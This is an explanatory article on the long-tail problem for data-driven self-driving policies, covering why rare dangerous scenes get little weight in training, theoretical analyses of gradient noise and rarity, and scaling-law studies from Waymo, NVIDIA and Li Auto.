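# The Long-Tail Problem for Data-Driven Driving Policies

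## What is the long-tail problem in automated driving?

The long-tail problem in automated driving is the difficulty of making a car drive safely in situations that are individually rare but together account for much of the risk. Examples include a sofa lying on the motorway, a cyclist falling over in front of the car, and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Modern driving systems learn much of their behaviour from recordings of real traffic, which contain almost no such situations. The name comes from the shape of a graph that sorts driving situations from common to rare, with a tall head of routine situations, such as lane-following and waiting at lights, and a very long tail of unusual ones.

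### How a driving system works

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Sensors come first. The cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras show the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. A detailed stored map adds what the street looked like before. Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, rely on cameras alone.

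Suppose a woman steps off the kerb from behind a van. The perception module uses sensor readings to identify her as a pedestrian and estimate her position and speed. Prediction forecasts where she and everyone else nearby will be over the next several seconds. Planning selects a path and speed for the car, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The driving policy maps what the car perceives to a path or to control commands.

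In a modular system, engineers build and test each of these pieces separately, which makes faults easier to trace. The weakness is in how modules share information. Each passes the next a description in a fixed format, and anything the format leaves out is lost. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a record for a vehicle that holds its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. Such a record has no field for a ladder sliding off the roof, even when that is the important fact. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that engineers may tune a perception module to a detection score that is only weakly related to driving well.

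Developers respond to this with end-to-end training, in which they train the whole chain together so that an error in the final path leads to adjustments all the way back to the processing of the raw images. The earliest end-to-end systems went straight from camera image to steering angle. Tesla moved to a single network with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code. Guan and colleagues point out that many current systems are still end-to-end but keep intermediate descriptions of the scene and train them to serve the plan.

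Waymo's approach is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design whose components exchange learned representations and train together, but also produce an explicit list of objects and road features. A separate onboard layer can then check each proposed path before the car follows it. The list is useful because the checking layer needs definite information to work with. Waymo presents this design as the only responsible one, though it has an interest in saying so because it built the system.

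An end-to-end driving system learns nearly everything, including its policy, from fleet data, the sensor and driving records that many vehicles collect in ordinary use or testing. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, called behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Developers then refine the policy with rewards for safe driving, on difficult cases from the fleet and on simulated ones. Waymo used to depend heavily on data from human driving, but now has far more miles from its own driverless cars. Its system also uses knowledge from outside the fleet, through a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. The company gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. If the lanes past it were clear, a system that looked only for free space could drive on through, but the language model can signal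 that the car should turn round or take another route.

### Who handles the rare case

How much the long tail matters depends heavily on whether a human has to be watching. The usual terms for this distinction come from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. The levels depend on the roles that the design gives to the human and the machine, not on how well either performs, so a driver who stops watching the road while using driver assistance still counts as the driver.

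For most purposes the line that counts runs between Level 2 and Level 4. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, sums up Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor", even though the system steers, accelerates and brakes. At Level 4 the system drives and the human rides, within a limited service area. (Level 3 is an awkward middle case, in which the system drives but a person must take over on request.)

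Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version its customers use, is a driver-assistance system. It can complete whole journeys, but the driver remains responsible for handling the long tail. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the driver may need to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. Safety therefore depends on how well the driver can intervene. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes a trial lawyer who says that older drivers with slow reactions or failing sight make "a poor backup for the software", though they would also gain most from a car that drove itself.

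A driverless car has no such backup at the wheel. Waymo opened three more cities to the public in September 2026, bringing its driverless service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla's robotaxi service covers parts of six metropolitan areas. It keeps mostly to slow roads and still has a safety driver in every car in the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Both companies restrict where their cars go. The roads, weather and other conditions a system is designed for are called its operational design domain. A narrow domain excludes some of the tail, but not events that can happen anywhere, such as a cyclist falling over.

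Waymo argues that no number of supervised miles can replace driverless ones, since human supervisors may handle novel situations themselves without realizing it. Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning holds up. If a person brakes early, the recording doesn't show what the system would have done.

### What is in the tail

People in the industry use "long tail", "edge case" and "corner case" more or less interchangeably, which conflates at least three different things.

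Some long-tail cases involve rare objects. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew, a technology news site, the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Animals and furniture on the road are other examples. Any problem they cause starts in perception, because such objects appear rarely or never in the network's training data.

The long tail also includes rare behaviour by other road users, which a system may fail to predict even when it perceives everything correctly. For example, it may recognise a car but not predict that the car will suddenly cut across three lanes of a freeway. Other cases are rare combinations of ordinary elements. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of unusual driving scenes from Waymo, includes a cable car crossing a busy intersection while another vehicle turns right. Everyone in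 the scene is behaving normally, but the planner has to deal with all of them at once. The number of possible combinations multiplies with every added element, so nobody could list them all.

Olson thinks general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with odd objects and that situations requiring reasoning about people are harder. This is the judgement of one executive whose company has its own technology to sell, but researchers who collect such scenes also consider more than the object itself. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of long-tail driving, counts a clip only if something unusual in it forces the car to respond, for instance by braking. A disco ball on the pavement would not qualify, but it would if it rolled into the lane.

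Whether a situation is rare also depends on the data it is compared with. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an observation with a probability close to zero under the system's training data. They point out that an earlier classification lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, while the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Fog is a corner case for a network trained only in clear weather, but it stops being one once the training data includes enough fog.

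### Rarity, difficulty and severity

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) states that "not every rare case is difficult", even if developers never saw it. For example, a car painted in a pattern never seen before is still shaped like a car, and the right response is the same as for any other car.

A driving situation can also be difficult without being rare. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) distinguish rare examples from hard ones by whether more data would help. The network does badly on pedestrians in Halloween costumes because it was trained on few of them, and more examples should fix that. A pedestrian almost wholly hidden behind a truck is hard because the sensors pick up very little, and more examples would not supply the missing information. Not every mistake comes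 from the long tail. School buses are on the road every weekday, yet Waymo's cars have had trouble driving around them, and Tech Brew notes that many such failures do not count as edge cases.

Finally, severity is how much harm follows if the car makes a mistake. Passing a row of parked cars is very common, but a child may run out between them, so a careful driver slows down. Schmidt and colleagues call this a "risky scenario", one that is present in the training data but could still lead to a collision. They also describe the opposite, a novel scenario with no added danger. Cases that are both rare and severe make the long tail a safety problem, and it is worse if they are also difficult.

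### Does the shape of the tail matter?

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, object to the term "long tail" because people use it without a formal definition and because, they argue, the shape of the distribution of dangerous events makes no essential difference. They attribute the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the very large number of variables that describe each one, including the weather, the road layout and what every other road user is doing. Danger can arise in countless settings, for example when a vehicle misidentifies an object or misjudges a pedestrian, and the data contain very little about any particular way it might happen.

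There is a good reason to take their side. How rare a "kind" of situation is depends on how finely one divides situations up. A pedestrian crossing the road is common. A pedestrian crossing at night, in sleet, from behind a bus, pushing a bicycle, is rare, and one could go on adding details until every moment of driving was unique. The shape of the curve is therefore partly a product of the labels. The shortage of information about dangerous combinations is not, and relabelling does nothing to relieve it. (Liu and Feng also give a formal analysis of how rarity disrupts training.)

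Their paper is out of date in one respect. They gave the problem as a main reason why no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available, but anyone in 14 American cities can now hail one. Rare events evidently do not rule out driverless service in selected places, though they may still affect how the cars behave in the worst moments.

Xu and colleagues started from 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then removed about 70 per cent of that, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the driving. That share depends on what Waymo chose to count, and most of the scenes it includes are awkward but nowhere near a crash. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the data its fleet collects is helpful, which is a looser statement about usefulness rather than a measured frequency of danger.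 Liu and Feng estimate that in safety-critical perception tasks, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the standard remedies usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

Events that are rare for one driver can be frequent across a fleet. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it should expect several such events every week.

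### Expected loss and implicit discounting

A network that copies human drivers is typically trained to reduce the gap between what it proposes and what the human did, averaged over all the recorded moments. This average, called the expected loss, weights each kind of situation by its frequency. If unusual scenes make up 0.03 per cent of the data and the errors are equally large everywhere, halving the error in all of those scenes would lower the average by only 0.015 per cent, less than a barely noticeable improvement in lane-keeping would.

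It is reasonable to give rare harms less weight than common ones of the same size, because risk is harm multiplied by probability. But plain imitation doesn't take the harm into account. Driving half a metre too far to the right adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. This can lead to implicit discounting, where an outcome influences the car's behaviour less than its probability times its harm warrants, even though nobody wrote a rule to that effect. A finished car may not behave this way, because imitation is seldom its only training. Developers can reward larger safety margins in the later stage that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, and a checking layer like Waymo's can reject a path that risks a collision, however rare such scenes were in the data.

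## Why does training give rare dangers so little weight?

Suppose an engineer sorts all driving into types of situation, and type i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the recorded clips. If the policy's average loss on clips of that type is ℓᵢ, the expected loss is

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

Training changes the network's parameters so as to make L smaller. Now let hᵢ be the average harm that the policy's errors cause in situations of type i. The expected harm is a sum of the same form:

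H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Both sums contain the same probabilities, so rarity alone can't explain why a danger would count for less in L than in H. The recorded clips may include no example of the danger, the loss may be a bad measure of harm, or the many ordinary clips may outweigh the few dangerous ones during training. These problems call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

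### A one-in-a-million scenario

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), of the driver-assistance and self-driving supplier Mobileye, describe a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. They point out that if such a scene has probability p, failing in it every time adds only an amount of order p to the training objective.

Suppose one clip in a million shows the fallen motorcyclist, and the policy's loss is 5 on that clip and 0.1 on ordinary clips. Suppose also that failing in this scene does a million times as much harm as an error on an ordinary clip.

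| | Ordinary clips | Fallen motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clips | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Average loss | 0.1 | 5 |
| Contribution to L | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| Share of L | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| Harm per clip (ordinary = 1) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Contribution to H | 1 | 1 |
| Share of H | 50% | 50% |

The numbers are invented but plausible. If 300 equally common types made up the 0.03 per cent of driving that Xu and colleagues kept, each would have a frequency of one in a million. An ordinary error might be a slightly jerky stop that costs a passenger one cent's worth of comfort. A million times that is $10,000, far less than the cost of a death.

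Fixing this one failure completely would halve the expected harm but lower L only from 0.100005 to 0.1, a change too small for an engineer to notice on the training curve. Regular test scores can also hide a rare failure and its repair. *M4World* (2026) presents a generator of synthetic driving video. In one of its experiments, a perception network trained on 50,000 real clips detected only 1.0 per cent of trucks hauling trees. Adding 500 synthetic clips of such trucks raised that to 69.7 per cent, but the score on the regular test set rose only from 66.7 to 66.8 per cent.

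### No example in the data

If a type of danger appears in a clip with probability p, the chance that none of N independently drawn clips shows it is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to exp(−pN) when p is small. For a danger that occurs once in 10 million clips, a dataset of 10 million clips would contain one example on average, but the chance that it contains none is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. The developer would need about 46 million clips to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

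Real clips are not independent, which usually makes the problem worse. Cars in a fleet drive the same streets repeatedly, and a fleet confined to a desert city will never record a snowplough, however many clips it collects.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a very simple learner that memorises every type of item it has seen and errs only on new ones. It errs on type i only when that type is absent from all N training examples and then comes up. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected error is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N over all types. Types much more common than 1/N contribute little because the learner has already seen them. Any single type much rarer than 1/N contributes little because it hardly ever comes up. Most of the error therefore comes from types with a probability of around 1/N. With ten times as much data, the learner masters those types but still fails, typically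 on types about ten times rarer.

A neural network can generalise between similar events. One that has seen many fallen cyclists may cope with a fallen motorcyclist, so the relevant frequency p is that of all events similar enough to learn from. If the data contain nothing similar, changing the weights in the loss can't help, because there are no examples to reweight.

### Prediction error and harm

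Behaviour cloning usually penalises a departure from the human's path by its size, whatever its direction and whatever is in the way.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested how well distance from the human expert's path tracks danger. Annotators compared three planners' paths with the expert's in 151 scenes from Waymo's long-tail dataset and judged whether each departure introduced a new threat. The planner that stayed closest to the expert, at an average of 2.44 metres over five seconds, introduced a threat in 65 per cent of the scenes, compared with 51 per cent for the planner that strayed furthest, at 2.62 metres.

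The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three planners, whose displacements fall within 18 centimetres of each other. The annotators also had instructions to count possible future risks, so the 65 per cent figure is far from a crash rate. Within each planner's output, larger displacements did go with more threats. An engineer can therefore learn something about danger from displacement, but not enough to say which of two good planners is safer.

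In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran a policy called VaVAM in a simulator built from real driving logs. Surprisingly, its plans were closer to the human's path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in episodes it completed (2.0 metres). This may be partly an artefact, because a car that swerves around an aggressive simulated vehicle leaves the human's path for a good reason, and a car that crashes early has had less time to drift from it.

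Zhang and colleagues also smoothed the middle of each plan and left its endpoint alone. This brought VaVAM's plans only 3 centimetres closer to the human path on average, but raised a driving score that combines progress, safety and comfort from 23.1 to 39.6. For another policy, UniAD, the smoothing moved the plans 3 centimetres further from the human path, yet the score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3. Zhang and colleagues explain that the usual loss treats every point on the path alike, so the distant points, where errors are largest, supply most of the training signal. In VaVAM's plans, however, overlaps with other road users were most common 2.5 seconds ahead, where they affected 8.2 per cent of points, compared with 3.5 per cent at the endpoint.

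This mismatch between loss and harm does not depend on rarity. In the worked example, the motorcyclist scene has 50 times the loss of ordinary driving and a million times the harm, so L underweights it by a factor of 20,000 relative to ordinary driving. The probability p cancels out of that comparison, so the factor would be the same if motorcyclists fell in front of the car every day. The mismatch affects rare dangers more only to the extent that severe harm is concentrated in unusual scenes.

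### Liu and Feng's theorem

Even when the data contain the rare scene, the network has to learn from it. At each training step, a program draws a batch of n clips, computes the gradient for each clip (the direction in which to change the parameters to do better on that clip), and averages the results. This average estimates the true gradient over all driving. Liu and Feng formally analyze how noisy the estimate is when only a few of the clips matter.

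Call the safety-critical situations B, with probability p, and all the others A. Let Y be one component of the gradient from a single clip. The theorem compares two estimates. One is the ordinary average of Y over the batch. The other is the same average with the Y of every ordinary clip replaced by zero. Liu and Feng make two assumptions:

- Ordinary clips contribute nothing to the gradient on average: E[Y·1_A] = 0, where 1_A is 1 for clips in A and 0 otherwise.
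- Gradients from critical clips are, in mean square, the same size as gradients overall: E[Y²·1_B] = p·E[Y²].

Under the assumption about ordinary clips, both estimates have the same mean, so zeroing those clips introduces no bias. With the assumption about gradient size as well, the variance of Y·1_B is

p·E[Y²] − (E[Y])² ≤ p·(E[Y²] − (E[Y])²) = p·Var(Y).

The inequality holds because p is at most 1. Dividing both sides by n gives the result for a batch: the ordinary estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of the estimate that uses only critical clips. For a one-in-a-million event, that is at least a million times. (Liu and Feng write that the variance grows "exponentially with the rarity", but they define rarity as the negative logarithm of p, so this is plain inverse proportion.)

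The algebra is sound, but it is doubtful that both assumptions ever hold at the same time for a driving policy. Early in training, the network has not yet learned to stay in its lane, and ordinary clips supply nearly all of the useful gradient. Liu and Feng defend the assumption that ordinary clips supply none of it with an example from a different task, in which a network learns to steer the surrounding traffic into adversarial manoeuvres to test a car. Uneventful traffic contributes little to learning that task, but for a driving policy the assumption becomes plausible only late in training, once the network has learned ordinary driving.

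Their defence of the assumption about gradient size relies on the start of training, when the parameters are random and so the gradients have no particular connection with danger. Later on, the clips that the policy still gets wrong should produce larger gradients. If gradients in the worked example were proportional to losses, those from the motorcyclist scene would be 50 times the ordinary size, and their mean square would be 2,500 times the ordinary value. With the factor of 2,500 included, the same algebra gives a guaranteed ratio of about 400 instead of a million.

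Liu and Feng say that neither condition is strictly necessary in practice, and a ratio of 400 is still a lot of noise. But removing the ordinary clips doesn't add any dangerous ones. If an event occurs in one clip in a million and each batch has 1,000 clips, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no example of it, and the cleaner estimate in those batches is zero.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, work out how many steps a network needs to learn one rare type of example. They construct a small artificial network with one hidden layer. Ninety percent of its training examples belong to one common type, which has two equally correct labels, much as a driver may pass an obstacle on either side. Each example of this type gets one of the two labels at random, with equal probability. The other 10% cover many rare types,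 each with one correct label. The researchers train the network with plain stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time.

To learn a given rare type, the network has to move one particular number, a weight in its hidden layer, in the right direction. Every appearance of the type pushes the weight the right way by about the same amount. After T steps the type has appeared about pT times, so

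signal ≈ pT.

The common examples push on the same weight. Because their labels are coin tosses, these pushes go one way as often as the other and average out to zero, but they don't cancel exactly. They add up like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows as √T. Each push also points in a more or less random direction in a space of d dimensions, and only about 1/√d of it falls along the direction that matters. So

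noise ≈ √(T/d).

Dividing one by the other gives a signal-to-noise ratio of p√(Td). For the network to learn the type reliably, that ratio must be at least about 1, which means

T ≳ 1/(d·p²).

With d = 1,000, a one-in-a-million type needs about a billion steps and appears roughly 1,000 times in them. A type ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps and appears about 10,000 times. Hutter's memorising learner needs only one example of each type, however rare it is. If the result carried over to real systems, collecting more of the same driving would improve them very slowly. Averaging each step over a larger batch would reduce the number of steps but not the total number of examples needed.

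The answer depends heavily on d, and it isn't clear what number in a real driving network corresponds to d. If d were a million, a one-in-a-million type would need only a million steps, about as many as it takes to see the type once, and the noise would hardly matter.

The random walk may also stop. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's ideal solution, the hidden units that handle rare examples don't respond to common ones, so common examples give those units no gradient. The noise term therefore describes a phase before the units have specialised, and the paper doesn't work out how long that phase lasts. The appendix gives an order-of-magnitude argument about a network made for the purpose, although their companion post calls the result a rigorous proof.

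They conjecture that deep networks would do even worse. That could be right, but developers already use many techniques that the toy example leaves out. The companion post lists some of them as ways to improve the signal, including pretrained image networks and extra training tasks such as object tracking. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument, because the post uses it to introduce the company's own alternative to plain scaling, built around an in-house tool called Meteor.

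*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical paper on why networks memorise odd examples, takes nearly the opposite view of long-tailed data. It argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is too little data on rare and atypical instances, not label noise. The two accounts needn't conflict, since they can apply to different ranges of p. In a single pass over a billion examples with d = 1,000, types much rarer than one in a billion would mostly be absent, and only more data could help. Types between one in a billion and one in a million would mostly be present, but the toy network would fail to learn them because of the noise.

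### Slow learning without noise

Gradient descent can also learn rare cases more slowly than common ones when there is no noise. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* with a deliberately oversimplified model. Each type of case has its own parameter, and the loss for that type is half the square of the parameter's error. One step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the error by (1 − αp), where p is the type's frequency, so a fraction (1 − αp)^t of the error remains after t steps. With α = 1 and a frequency of one in a million, 37 per cent of the error remains after a million steps. A much bigger step size would speed this up but make training unstable on the most common type.

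The effect also appears in real networks. Kunstner and colleagues altered a standard set of handwritten digits so that half the images belonged to ten classes with about 5,000 examples each, and the other half to about 10,000 classes with five examples each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, even when every step used the whole dataset. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients, made progress on both halves.

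The choice of optimiser matters, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analysed only plain gradient descent. Adam would not necessarily solve their network's problem, though. In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) study sign descent, a simple relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount regardless of gradient size. They prove that it avoids the slow learning of rare words in a minimal language model. When training uses random batches, however, their guarantees include extra noise terms that can hide the advantage unless the batches are large. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that sign descent scales better than gradient descent only if the frequency of the k-th most common item falls off no faster than 1/k, and in the Mobileye construction it falls off faster.

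All three of these papers are about language or image classification, and driving differs from language in how much of the data is rare. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, so a model that fails to learn them has a noticeably poor average loss. Unusual scenes make up so little of driving that a model can fail to learn them without noticeably worsening its average loss.

### Is this discounting?

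A learner would do no implicit discounting if it used hᵢ in place of each ℓᵢ, had unlimited data, and found the best possible parameters. It would then minimise H, in which every danger counts for exactly its probability times its harm. H is still an expectation, so taking an average cannot cause the discounting.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead blame expected loss itself, and propose that training should reduce the average loss in whichever scenario currently has the highest. They argue that a failure that happens every time a scene recurs is unacceptable, however rare the scene is. This is a defensible safety standard, but it differs from probability times harm. Given equal losses, a worst-case objective gives as much weight to a scene that occurs once in a trillion clips as to one that occurs once in a thousand.

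The wrong weights may also do no damage. If one network can achieve the lowest possible loss on every type, it minimises L whatever the weights are, provided none is zero. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a statistical version of this. If the family of models includes the true one and there are enough data, ordinary unweighted training is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor, even when the cases that matter occur at different frequencies in the training data. Weighting can be better when no model in the family is exactly right, so that reducing error on some cases increases it on others.

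But "enough data" is a demanding condition. The error bound that Ge and colleagues derive gets large when the training data barely cover the cases of interest. For a rare type that shares no parameters with other types, the bound scales as 1/(pN).

Weighting the loss by harm is therefore the right correction in principle but unreliable in practice. In a million clips, the developer should expect one fallen motorcyclist. If that clip is present, about half of the harm-weighted objective depends on it, including any error in its labels. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, also found that in deep networks that can fit all their training data, weighting the examples has an effect early on that fades as training continues. Some standard techniques for preventing overfitting restore part of the effect, but they don't let engineers set its strength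 directly. The fading is consistent with the argument about trade-offs, since a network that fits every training clip has no errors left to redistribute.

Absence lowers the weight training gives a type, even though the type's average share of the clips over many possible datasets is exactly p. Some developers would happen to have no example and others would have two or three. Having two doesn't make up for having none, and Hutter's learner gains nothing from the second example.

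Some philosophers recommend ignoring small probabilities on purpose. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because in some situations anyone who always maximises expected value will almost certainly end up destitute. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the advice such a rule gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Below the threshold, the rule also gives no reason to prefer a much smaller risk to a small one, or a bad outcome to a far worse one.

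Most of these objections don't apply to the training objective, L. A threshold of one in 100,000 would remove the fallen motorcyclist, while L keeps the scene at 0.005 per cent. If such falls became twice as common, their contribution to L would double, but the threshold rule would still exclude them. Splitting the scene into daytime and night-time versions doesn't change L, but it can put both versions below a threshold that the original scene met. Only the objection about severity also applies to L, which doesn't include the harm either.

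A limited training run creates something close to a probability threshold. A dataset of N clips probably contains no examples of event types much rarer than 1/N, and in the Mobileye network, T training steps leave types rarer than about 1/√(dT) unlearned. These boundaries are blurred, and they move as developers collect more data or train for longer, but neither takes account of how much harm an event would cause. The way events are divided into types also matters, because whether a fall at night belongs to the same type as a fall by day depends on how far the network generalises from one to the other. When engineers write an explicit risk threshold into a motion planner, other people at least have a number they can dispute.

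## Does collecting more driving data solve the problem?

More data makes driving policies better at predicting what a human driver would do, and the improvement follows a regular trend. Hardly any studies have separately measured safety in rare emergencies, so it is much less clear whether more data also makes the policies safe in those situations.

The case for scale is simple. A larger dataset is less likely to miss a rare danger altogether, and it holds more events that resemble the danger without matching it exactly. Experience with language models encourages this view, since their errors have fallen predictably as developers added data and computing power. The usual description of such a trend, called a scaling law, is

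error ≈ floor + b × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data, b is a constant, and the floor is the error that no amount of data would remove. The exponent α sets the pace. If α is 0.4, ten times as much data removes 60 per cent of the error above the floor. If α is 0.1, it removes only 21 per cent.

### Scaling laws for driving

The largest published measurements come from three companies. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 networks of different sizes on driving by the company's human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a simple network that turns camera images directly into a path (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The third study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes from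 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners. All three studies measured open-loop error, which is the difference between the policy's output and a recording, and ran closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change what happens next.

| | Baniodeh and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 447,000 hours | 16 to 8,192 hours | 10,000 to 4 million clips (about 30,000 hours) |
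| Input | Road users' positions, map, traffic lights | Camera images | Camera images and lidar |
| Open-loop error | Power law in computing power, plus a floor | α ≈ 0.40, plus a floor | α ≈ 0.19, no floor fitted |
| Closed-loop result | Failures fell as computing power grew | No gain after 256 hours | Safety gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips |
| Results split by | Type of road user | Manoeuvre | Scenario type, including two rare ones |

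Waymo's closed-loop result is the best evidence that scale helps. Each network drove 30-second simulated scenarios and failed if it collided or if it travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver had. The researchers adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive, so that none could score well by driving too cautiously. Failures fell along much the same curve as the training loss.

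But that count combines collisions with cases where the car drove too slowly. The test scenarios were chosen to be interesting and diverse, and the results don't show whether performance improved as fast in the rarest scenarios as in the rest. The networks also received the positions of other road users as input, so the experiment couldn't reveal a failure to recognise a strange object. It also varied model size and data together. For each increase in computing power, it was best to enlarge the network about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving results.

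NVIDIA's figures are more discouraging. If the error of the network trained on 16 hours is set to 1, the fitted curve falls to about 0.58 at 8,192 hours and eventually levels off at 0.54. Unlimited data of the same kind would therefore remove only about 7 per cent of the remaining error. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000.

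Some of that floor comes from the network rather than the data. A version with a larger image-processing part needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's result with 8,192. In closed loop, however, neither more data nor a bigger planner helped beyond a certain point. On two motorway routes with little traffic, the simulated car still left the drivable area about once a kilometre, which is a more basic problem than the long tail. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift, in which a car that drifts slightly reaches positions its training data never covered.

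The three closed-loop results do not necessarily contradict one another, because the companies used different simulators, networks and definitions of failure, and Waymo had over 50 times as much driving data as NVIDIA. But the results do show that a better match to recorded driving does not always bring a proportionate gain in safety.

### Studies that look at rare cases

Zheng and colleagues measured two uncommon manoeuvres separately. Judging by their labels, one is changing lanes to leave for a side road and the other is joining a main road. The researchers kept the training set at 2 million clips but increased the number showing each manoeuvre. Increasing the lane-change clips from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the path error by a third, and increasing the joining clips from 643 to 2,569 cut it by about a quarter.

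If the manoeuvre improved at the average rate, given by the overall exponent of 0.19, cutting its error by a third by collecting more of everything would take about eight times as much data. That is more than 14 million extra clips, compared with fewer than 17,000 targeted ones. The mixture of data can therefore matter far more than the total. However, the test was open-loop and covered awkward manoeuvres rather than emergencies.

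The same study also includes evidence that more data can help. The researchers removed every clip of two other scenario types, one of them steering around an obstacle at motorway speed, and trained on the remaining 21. With 50,000 clips, the policy did markedly worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had seen, but with 2 million the gap was much smaller. The policy had apparently combined fast driving with steering around obstacles, which it had learned separately. Many long-tail scenes are odd combinations of ordinary elements, so this kind of generalisation could make a large ordinary dataset useful in the tail. Handling a fallen motorcyclist would require far more generalisation than this.

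More recently, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on increasing numbers of nine-second scenes, then used a simple classifier to read each network's predictions about nearby vehicles from its internal activity. With more data, a policy that copied human drivers got better at disregarding distant vehicles that didn't matter, but in near-collisions it still detected the dangerous vehicle too late. Replacing a mistaken internal prediction with the correct one often made the planned path safer, so the late prediction was at least part of the cause of the unsafe plans.

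Closed-loop performance for that policy levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. That is only 50 hours of driving, so the result is weak evidence of what a company with hundreds of thousands of hours could achieve. A policy that learned by trial and error in simulation collided much less often, with no more than 10,000 scenes. The training method may matter more than the amount of data, at least at this scale.

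Researchers have also begun to fit separate scaling laws to different kinds of data. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, grouped clips by city and estimated the gain from adding n clips from one city as

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here, a is the most that the city's data can contribute, and τ sets how quickly adding more stops helping. The program repeatedly adds a clip from whichever city is expected to give the largest gain. It matched the driving score from training on all the clips while using 42 per cent fewer. But to fit such a curve, a developer must first train on different amounts of each kind of data, which is impossible for a danger that appears only twice in the archive.

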